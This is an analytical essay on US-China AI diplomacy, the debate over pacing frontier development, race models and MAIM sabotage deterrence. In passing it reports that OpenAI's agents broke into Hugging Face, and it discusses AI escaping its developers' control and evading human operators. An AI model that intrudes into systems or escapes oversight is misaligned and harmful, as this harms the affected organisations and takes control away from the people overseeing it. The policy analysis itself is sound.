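In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Few people would dispute this, but the statement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies and China had to differ publicly with a partner. The statement has no means of enforcement and covers only the decision to use the weapons, so either country may still use AI to detect an attack or to advise the leader who decides.

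Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first by an American president in almost nine years. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) said that the leaders wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Chinese officials have repeated since. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), an analysis by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals.

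Sheehan writes that the two countries agreed to establish a government dialogue on AI following the summit, and Reuters reported the plans in July. Neither country agreed to change how it develops or tests models. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the meeting with making dialogue on AI more pragmatic. The American specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were more doubtful about what the new channels would achieve.

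### What the Washington summit produced

The first talks took place shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held them during the eighth round of the two countries' trade negotiations. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the two sides, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent announced that the two sides had agreed on a hotline before Trump and Xi met.

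The leaders then endorsed the dialogue and the incident channel. Each government published its own account, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Subject | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The countries agreed to establish it |
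| Topics | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Alerts | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

The biggest difference is the name of the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese government used "AI" throughout. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also uses "AI". This need not cause trouble while Trump means AI in general, but it could if a later administration used "super intelligence" in its older sense, systems far beyond human ability, and argued that the channel covered only those.

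The two accounts agree on nearly everything else, and neither defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was also unclear what each government would have to tell the other. Two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

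The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why the definition of "incident" matters. If the word means a threat to national security, American officials could reasonably have decided that they did not need to tell Beijing. But if the agents had broken into Alibaba's systems, Chinese officials might have mistaken the intrusion for an attack by the US government, and a prompt call could have prevented retaliation.

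Governments will also have reasons to stay silent. An alert about an unreleased model would reveal that the model exists and some of what it can do. The channel may therefore work worst for unreleased models, which the other side knows least about. A hotline call may also go unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

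Some people in China want a stricter system. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two countries should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. It also proposed giving more countries a voice. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been short in September and that specific problems would have to wait for November.

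At the summit, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but made no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts cited in the article valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. That seems fair, since a working group can reduce the chance of a misunderstanding, but it does not give any developer a reason to slow down.

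### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. It was their third meeting of the year, and they were friendly in public despite the new chip curbs. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said progress was easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

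The most notable result on AI became public the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an understanding about military decisions. His wording, as AsiaOne reports it, changed as he spoke. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then ruled out autonomy for "major military actions", and later spoke of not launching a "major military operation" without human involvement.

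The broadest of these promises would cover a drone that chooses its own target, while the narrowest might require only that a general approve an offensive before thousands of drones choose their own targets. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

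The understanding covers more kinds of force than the 2024 statement, but it is less solid, because in 2024 both governments published the words Biden and Xi had agreed on. Xi was more general in Shenzhen, where, according to a Caixin headline, he said China and the United States should ensure that AI always remains under human control. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, but in the same interview he argued that American developers needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

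It is unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. But on 24 November, five days after the leaders met, a Caixin commentary still described the next round as set for November, which suggests it had not yet happened. Reuters' account of Bessent's interview mentions the military understanding but no separate session. Officials may have met quietly, since China's commerce ministry announced the September talks only several days after they took place. If they did not meet, the two governments missed the only date they had set.

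In that commentary, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the agenda should also cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an alert helps only after something has gone wrong. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices comes close to this, but each country would be free to ignore what it learned.

### Sheehan's case for "safety in parallel"

Sheehan thinks such an exchange is the most the two countries can manage for now. In July 2026, between the Beijing and Washington summits, he proposed an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own AI safer because an accident would hurt its own country, whatever the other did. Each country would make the most important decisions itself, and talks would help both make them well.

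Officials would warn each other about new threats and share methods for detecting dangerous abilities in AI models. For example, they might compare ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade a human operator. Researchers outside government could hold less sensitive discussions in what diplomats call Track II talks. Sheehan expects each side to learn from the other. American researchers have worked on the safety of frontier models for longer, while Chinese regulators have four years' experience of registering and testing AI services.

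The talks would also show each government how seriously the other takes the problem. A government that knows nothing about its rival's precautions tends to assume there are none. Chinese officials would convince nobody by announcing that they were testing for a danger, but if they could explain in detail how they run the tests and what the results mean, the Americans would learn that someone in Beijing had thought hard about it. Sheehan describes what the Americans would gain as confidence that the other side understands the problem, as opposed to trust in its intentions.

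This approach is attractive because neither side has to reveal its best models, accept inspectors or give up a lead. It also avoids the main Chinese objection to American proposals, which is that they would fix China in second place. Helping a rival with safety can serve a country's own interests. A Chinese system that escaped its developer's control would not be confined to China, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

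### Whether sharing safety methods gives away capability

One objection to sharing safety research is that a rival could use it to build stronger models. Sheehan accepts that working out how to test for an ability can be close to working out how to create it, so he would share only what helps safety much more than capability. For example, he thinks Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

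The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety and capability that precisely. Neither has a natural zero, so "2% more capable" has no clear meaning, and a technique's effects may appear only when a developer uses it at scale. One cautionary example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers concerned with safety helped to develop the method, and it then helped to turn language models into popular products.

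Sharing a test can give away capability more directly. Suppose American officials share an automated test that gives a model a point whenever it breaks into a practice computer network. A Chinese developer could run the test once to find out whether its model was dangerous. The developer could also run the test a million times during training and reward the model for every point, which would make the model better at breaking in. An American developer could do the same with a test that China shared.

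The two governments could reduce this danger by describing how they test models without sharing the tests themselves. They could tell each other at what stage they examine a model, how many attempts they allow it and what result would make them delay a release. Sheehan suggests moving to broader discussions of this kind if technical exchanges seem too risky. But each side learns less from a vaguer discussion. For some topics, such as designing pathogens, even a general description of what testers look for might be too much to share.

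On balance, the risk of leakage justifies choosing topics carefully but not refusing all exchanges. Chinese developers already learn a great deal from published research and American models, so a cautious conversation about testing would probably add little to their capabilities.

### The limits of acting in parallel

A more serious weakness is that better understanding may not change behaviour. Chinese and American officials could agree about a danger and still both go ahead, each afraid that the other would, as in RAND's game. Talks would help only if they convinced each side that the other was likely to hold back, and a government's knowledge of how to run a safety test is weak evidence that it will. Sheehan admits that the approach might not be enough and would then have to change quickly. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and thinks a non-proliferation treaty for AI is too ambitious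 a place to start.

Self-interest may also produce too little safety. Each government counts the harm an accident would do to its own country, but has less reason to count the harm to everyone else. A government that thinks the chance of disaster is small, or that losing the race would be almost as bad, could follow Sheehan's advice and still take risks that the other government finds unacceptable.

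Sheehan also insists that safety must not be used for bargaining. If Chinese officials offered to do more on safety in return for looser chip controls, he would want the Americans to refuse, because a half-hearted concession would not make anyone's models safer. He is probably right about technical work, which depends on people wanting to solve the problem. His position is harder to defend for a burdensome limit on development, which a government may accept only if it gets something in return.

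The existing talks make it difficult to separate AI safety from trade. Bessent and He Lifeng are the two countries' chief trade negotiators, and China's commerce ministry intends to continue the AI discussions within the same trade mechanism. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, so the officials discussing AI safety will be bargaining over tariffs at the same time.

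## Keeping a lead and slowing down without the rival

The talks have not limited what any developer may build, so some people look for ways to make AI safer without Beijing's cooperation. The United States could lengthen its lead and use part of it for safety work, or it could slow its own developers while China carries on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for both but admits that wanting to stay ahead is in tension with wanting to be careful.

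### The argument for a lead

In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei said that if the two countries were evenly matched at every stage, almost nothing would stop them from pushing ahead. But if the United States were two years ahead, he said, it might be able to spend six months making its own systems safe and still lead. He called this his best guess and warned that it might be futile.

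A country can increase its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up uses up the time the lead was supposed to provide, so Amodei favoured export controls, which widen the gap without requiring American developers to hurry.

In May 2026 Anthropic built a policy on this idea. Its argument depends on five claims:

1. When the two countries are neck and neck, developers test less and governments are slower to regulate.
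2. A lead of 12 to 24 months would give American developers time to be careful.
3. They would use that time for safety.
4. China is more likely to cooperate on safety when it is well behind.
5. Democracies would use the resulting power better than the Chinese Communist Party would.

The models described earlier support the claim about close races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can take more safety precautions as its margin grows, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that countries compete less when they know they are far apart in the race. But however far China fell behind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be close to one another.

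### Whether a leader would spend its lead

Amodei argues that one law can solve the problem of domestic rivals by binding them all. A lead over China is therefore useful for safety only if the United States also restrains its own companies. Yet Anthropic's paper recommends tightening chip controls, stopping distillation and promoting American AI abroad, none of which would slow an American developer. In the paper's preferred scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, whereas a country that used its lead to slow down for safety would see it shrink.

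A lead can also become a reason not to slow down. In May, when Trump called off the signing of his order on early access, he treated the US lead as something to protect rather than as a chance to slow down.

Even a leader willing to use its lead for safety work might not have a long enough one. In Amodei's example, the United States uses a quarter of its lead. At that rate, a 12-month lead would give three extra months for safety work, and a 24-month lead would give six. The 2026 lead of roughly four to nine months would give one or two. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. To gain even one year, American developers would have to use all of a 12-month lead or half of a 24-month lead, which are the shortest and longest leads that Anthropic hopes for.

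Others think a year or two would not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If that is right, no realistic lead is long enough, and the United States will probably need an agreement with China.

### Whether seeking a lead makes the rival hurry

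Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 would alarm many people in Beijing. In it, Chinese companies sell AI to few countries outside a narrow group of autocracies, and Washington uses its advantage as leverage over China on AI, trade and strategic competition. A Chinese official who expected this would have good reason to ask for more money and more chips. There is little direct evidence so far that American policy has made China more eager to race. Even if it did, chip controls could still succeed if they reduced China's ability to race by more than they increased its desire to.

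Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a more general case against racing. A government might race to superintelligence because it believes that the winner will gain a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs and argue that they make the race extremely dangerous:

- *War between great powers.* If a rival's superintelligence would leave a country defenceless, that country has a reason to act before the rival finishes it.
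- *Loss of control.* A system able to defeat a great power might also be able to escape the people who built it, and a race leaves them less time to prevent that.
- *Damage to liberal democracy.* Whoever controlled such a system might be able to ignore courts, legislatures and voters at home.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's game is also a trust dilemma when the shared harm is large. Each country then races only if it doubts that the other will hold back, so good enough evidence that the rival is holding back would remove the reason to race.

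The argument works well against people who say that second place means ruin, since they have to explain why China would do nothing to prevent its own. It is weaker against someone who expects a long competition with no final winner, as Anthropic says it does. But Anthropic also hopes for a "commanding lead" by 2028, which Beijing might find almost as threatening. The argument also depends on governments taking the danger seriously. A government that considers loss of control unlikely may prefer winning to mutual restraint, which would turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

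### Whether a lead improves the terms for talks

Anthropic believes safety talks with China are most promising when the United States has a large lead in AI capability. The United States would then have more to offer, such as access to its technology, and China would have more to gain from a limit on American AI development.

The history of nuclear weapons gives this little support. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries agreed on their first limits on strategic missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A follower may see an early agreement as a way to keep it behind, and many Chinese strategists now see American proposals this way. A large lead may still make an agreement easier to enforce, because a distant follower needs longer to benefit from cheating.

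In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei gave a different account of what would change China's mind. He said that real cooperation would require very strong evidence that AI threatened every country, and he urged people who wanted a pause to produce it. Such evidence would matter just as much to China if neither country had a lead.

### Who would hold the power

Anthropic wants democratically elected governments to be responsible for the most capable AI, but companies build and run it. Amodei acknowledged this problem in January 2026, writing, "I think the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He pointed out that these companies control large data centres, know best how to use their models, and in some cases could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

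Governments may not be safer. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Amodei presents the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of AI-powered tyranny. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that if the risks are as large as he believes, a single group of countries cannot govern them for everyone. It proposes giving a body with wider legitimacy, made up of the United Nations and regional organisations working together, the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

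An American lead may well be better than a Chinese one, but that doesn't show that one country's dominance is better than shared limits. The case for an American lead also assumes that American courts and legislators could restrain both the companies and the president, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives reason to question that.

### Proposals to slow down at home

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that gathered 1,386 signatures. It warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but it did not call for a slowdown yet. One signatory commented that pacing would work only internationally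 and that doing it badly could make things worse.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* replied that starting with domestic regulation might be good, although the group's long-term plan puts an international agreement first.

Amodei joined the call in September. In his essay he argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about how advanced AI might go wrong. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

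In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation with five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as its employees.
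- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- The government could block a model that passed a capability threshold unless safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period is the most direct limit on speed. If each model helps build the next, progress can accelerate with every generation, and a compulsory wait makes each generation take longer. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period itself.

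Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, or making models behave as people intend. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In its October share filing, Anthropic had suggested that it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, so delaying alone, even briefly, is a change.

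### How much time the proposals would buy

In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and the company can presumably use what it learns when the training run begins. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to make this particular AI model safer or harder to steal.

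Waiting periods would have a larger effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how long they would delay superintelligence. The table combines its results with Lifland's medians, which are for the case where developers apply the wait to every new model throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
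|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

During each wait, researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker, so the wait has a limited effect, though the lost time adds up over several generations of models. Even the longer wait would add much less than the year or two that Amodei wants. All these figures come from one forecasting model, so they don't independently confirm one another.

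The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, but changed the figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) after learning that Anthropic's own wait would last 14 days. He thinks the driver has to stop. The AI Futures Project also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the project would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.

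OpenAI has proposed limiting how capable AI may become instead of how fast it improves. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to superintelligence and to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that developers use perplexity as a shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

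Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, and if it gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. A single number is convenient for an agreement, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or planning without making it better at predicting text. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. If Chinese developers did not accept the limit, they could also catch up with American developers that had stopped at it, and then pass them.

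### Whether such rules protect the leading companies

Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry shaping regulation for its own benefit, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei had noted in September that Anthropic's support for regulation sometimes drew this accusation.

The charge has some basis. Risk assessments, licensed tests and embedded evaluators are a small expense for Anthropic but could be a serious one for a start-up. A general slowdown also favours whichever companies are ahead when it begins.

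The best reply is that some of these rules would burden the leaders most. Anthropic applies its 14-day wait only to models that advance the frontier, so a company catching up could use each new model immediately under a law written the same way. Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission, though that is the company's own account.

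Capability thresholds are more open to the charge, because a newcomer would reach them just as it became a serious competitor. If the thresholds kept newcomers out, the race might become less dangerous, because risk rises with the number of developers in several of the models described earlier. But a few companies would then hold more of the power that Amodei himself worries about.

### How far a leader can slow down alone

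The larger objection to slowing down in the United States is that China might overtake it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that keeps racing whatever the leader does. The inputs are scenario assumptions, not estimates of either country. As in Gan's earlier paper, developing AI that surpasses human scientists takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops.

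The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. If a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, then:

follower's speed = a + δG

In the full model, the follower's own research also accelerates as its compute grows and its models improve. If that speed is held constant, the time it needs to catch a leader that stops is:

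catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Diffusion fades as the gap closes because the follower has less left to learn from the leader, so catching up takes longer than the six-month lag. In the constant-speed version, the two assumptions about timing are consistent if diffusion provides about 80% of the follower's speed at the start. The table uses that share to show what happens after the leader stops.

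| Months since the leader stopped | Share of the gap remaining | Follower's speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% |
| 6 | 31% | 45% |
| 9 | 12% | 30% |
| 12 | 0% | 20% |

The model takes the 12 months as an input and calculates how much diffusion they would require. With less diffusion, the follower would catch up sooner. It would take 7.6 months if it got only 41% of its initial speed from diffusion, and six if it got none. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from American developers.

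A leader can slow down and stay ahead for good, as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower advances through its own research. In the constant-speed version, that minimum is about a fifth of the leader's original speed. But a slower leader has less time to respond. If it halves its speed, the gap shrinks until the follower would need only about seven months to catch up.

In the full model, the leader must use at least 0.86% of its compute for capability research to stay ahead, compared with the 50% it uses when it races. The threshold is low partly because cutting research compute to a quarter only halves the speed of progress. But Gan's earlier paper found that the best pace for American developers on their own would use only 0.06%, which is below the threshold. At that pace, the follower would overtake them after about 14 months.

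### Why some domestic limits can backfire

Gan also calculates the chance that AI from either country causes a catastrophe. For the main results, Gan assumes that the first country to reach the final milestone ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to defend against the other's. The last column gives the results without that assumption, when both countries can reach the final milestone.

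| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe | Part that comes from the follower's AI | Chance if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months and do more safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| Use 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| Keep racing but raise safety to 25% of compute | 57% | 16% | 99% |
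| Keep the monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| Use only older models for AI research | 87% | 36% | 97% |

The risk ceiling and the rule about older models would both make the leader's own AI safer. Without the follower, the ceiling would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule would cut it to 68%. But when the follower is racing, both policies raise the chance above 80%, the level in an unrestricted race.

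Both limits backfire because they slow the leader mainly in the second half of the climb in capability, which takes only about three months at full speed and accounts for three-quarters of the danger. The follower can then draw level while the most dangerous models exist, so the world faces two very risky projects for longer. A fixed limit on research compute spreads the delay over the whole period, while a pause at the start lets safety knowledge build up before the danger peaks. In the model, a year of safety research, even at its usual level, cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%.

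This result matters for Amodei's plan because his waiting period also makes researchers use older models, and blocking models that are too risky resembles a risk ceiling. Gan's figures don't show that a 60-to-90-day wait would increase the danger, since the effect depends on the wait's length and on how close the follower is. But they are a reason for lawmakers to ask when a limit would slow developers, as well as by how much. The AI Futures Project also prefers caps on research compute to rules that block models at capability thresholds, but Gan borrowed several inputs from the group, so its agreement isn't independent support.

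The finding also depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. If both have to finish, the risk ceiling leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99%, the same as in a race, and the rule about older models reduces it slightly. But pausing without the rival also achieves much less, lowering the chance only to 94%. With the same pause, the chance would fall to 47% if the follower also adopted half of the leader's progress in safety, which is a strong reason to share safety research.

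Gan's results give some support to the case for a longer lead. Halving the rate of diffusion extends the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. If the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%. But about seven of those 11 percentage points come from the longer pause, so a leader that protected its lead without pausing for longer would miss most of the benefit. Slowing the follower's own research also helps. In the constant-speed version, a 10% cut in either its research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. Gan does not estimate what such measures would cost or whether they would work.

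The follower in the model never reacts to the leader, so the model cannot test the AI Futures Project's hope that an American pause would encourage China to stop. If both countries paused for 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 27%, only slightly lower than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. But a joint pause can last longer, because a leader that pauses alone has to restart after 12 months or let the follower overtake it.

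## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A real government that expected to lose could attack the leader's project before it succeeded, which the follower in Gan's model cannot do. Some strategists think the threat of such attacks could restrain both countries, while their critics think it could start a war.

### Why a state might attack first

A *preventive attack* is one that a state makes because it expects its rival to become much stronger later. It may attack even if neither side wants a war, because the rival cannot make a binding promise about how it will use power it doesn't have yet. The United States could promise never to use superintelligence against the Chinese government, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it had superintelligence. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a partial remedy, in which the United States trains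 its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. He doubts that it would accept such a strict limit.

Suppose Chinese leaders believe that the United States has a 40% chance of gaining a decisive advantage within a year, and that sabotage would halve that chance but carry a 10% risk of starting a war. A war would be twice as bad for them as American domination. Sabotage then removes as much expected harm as it adds (20% × 1 against 10% × 2). Attacking looks worthwhile if they put the American chance at 60%, but not if they put it at 20%.

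A government is therefore more likely to attack if it expects the leader to gain a decisive advantage before it can catch up or steal the leader's models. It also has more reason to attack soon if it thinks sabotage would work now but not later.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, discusses RAND research on whether the race makes war more likely and concludes that it does, "if people believe in powerful AI". Briefers who convince officials that AI will change the world may therefore also make them readier to attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise using a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised on an imaginary AI crisis. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. This is only weak evidence about real leaders, because participants risk nothing by being aggressive.

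Neither government seems to expect a sudden defeat so far, RAND's Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He says most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual contest. The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026, which warned about an intelligence explosion, may be a sign that this is changing. Fear of a sudden defeat can be dangerous even if it is unjustified. Rendall and colleagues point out that a mistaken fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

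### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposed using this danger to restrain both sides. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They named the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each power would expect its rivals to disable any project that looked like a bid for dominance, so none would attempt one. The threats range from covert sabotage to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks.

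The doctrine is a prediction that powerful states will act to stop a rival from building something that threatens their survival. It is also a recommendation that governments make their threats orderly by discussing red lines, escalating in steps and agreeing to inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that many critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. That is partly fair, because a frightened government might attack even without a doctrine. But a doctrine under which officials prepare attacks could also make those attacks easier to order.

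MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that favours halting the development of advanced AI. Most of the published debate concerns four requirements: a state must detect its rival's project in time, be able to stop it, make a threat the rival believes, and keep a limited attack from escalating.

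### Seeing the project in time

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. MIRI objects that developers approach this point gradually. If AI did 60% of a company's research in one quarter, 70% in the next and 80% in the one after, no single step would look like a reason to risk war. This problem is no longer remote, since employees of frontier companies warned in July 2026 that automated research might be close.

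Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't defined "enough", yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. But a vague threshold is much harder to enforce when the forbidden act is also hard to see. Everyone would notice a blackout, while a data centre that is automating AI research may look from outside just like one that is serving customers.

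Spies would have to find out what a model can do, which even its developer may not be able to predict. MIRI notes that a model can also gain abilities after its main training, when developers refine it or connect it to new tools. Better algorithms make the problem worse, because a developer could move ahead without building anything a satellite would detect.

MAIM also works best when AI progresses at an intermediate speed. If a recursion took six months to produce superintelligence, and a rival needed two months to detect it and one to decide what to do, the rival would have three months left to disrupt it. If the recursion took three weeks, it would be over before the rival noticed. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections give months to years, while MIRI considers a faster recursion plausible. Delaney adds that very slow progress would also undermine the doctrine, since the leader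 might never get far enough ahead to frighten anyone.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat is supposed to secure inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry it out. Espionage might be enough to start the process, but both sides would then be relying on their least reliable information while trust between them was at its lowest.

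### Being able to stop it

Frontier AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage today. Hendrycks and Khoja point to huge data centres that are hard to bury, weak security at most companies, and a fragile supply of chips. Critics doubt that a state could use these weaknesses to stop a rival's project for long. Mazarr thinks that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that developers could spread training across many sites, move it to hardened ones or rebuild what they had lost.

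A partial attack might achieve surprisingly little. In Gan's model, cutting a developer's research compute to a quarter only halves its speed. If the same relationship holds for smaller losses, destroying half of the compute would slow the developer to about 71% of its former speed. MIRI cites an estimate that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. By the same relationship, losing 11% of compute would slow research by about 6%.

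MIRI concludes, probably correctly, that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. But a delay may be all a close follower wants. If China were seven months behind and delayed American developers by six months, it would nearly erase their lead. A country years behind would gain much less from the same delay, which may be why Hendrycks and Khoja worry that Russia could prefer outright war.

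The United States could retaliate by sabotaging Chinese projects. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the two countries have commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. Mutual sabotage would be a crude way to slow the race, but developers would spend the lost time on repairs and security instead of safety research.

MAIM also conflicts with ordinary security. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that supporters of the doctrine might even go without the highest level of cybersecurity. But a project that Chinese intelligence can penetrate is also easier for criminals to penetrate, and perhaps easier for an AI system to escape from. Strong security creates a different problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to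 AGI* that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain, making deterrence dangerously unstable.

### Making the threat believable

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), an early RAND critique quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, objects that a threat to disable a project may not deter a government that badly wants it to succeed. The government would certainly lose the project by giving it up, but if it carries on, it loses the project only if the sabotage works.

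A simple calculation shows how reliable sabotage would have to be. Let V be the value a government places on success, K the cost of the project and s the chance that sabotage stops it. If giving up is worth zero, the government carries on as long as:

(1 − s)V > K, which means s < 1 − K/V.

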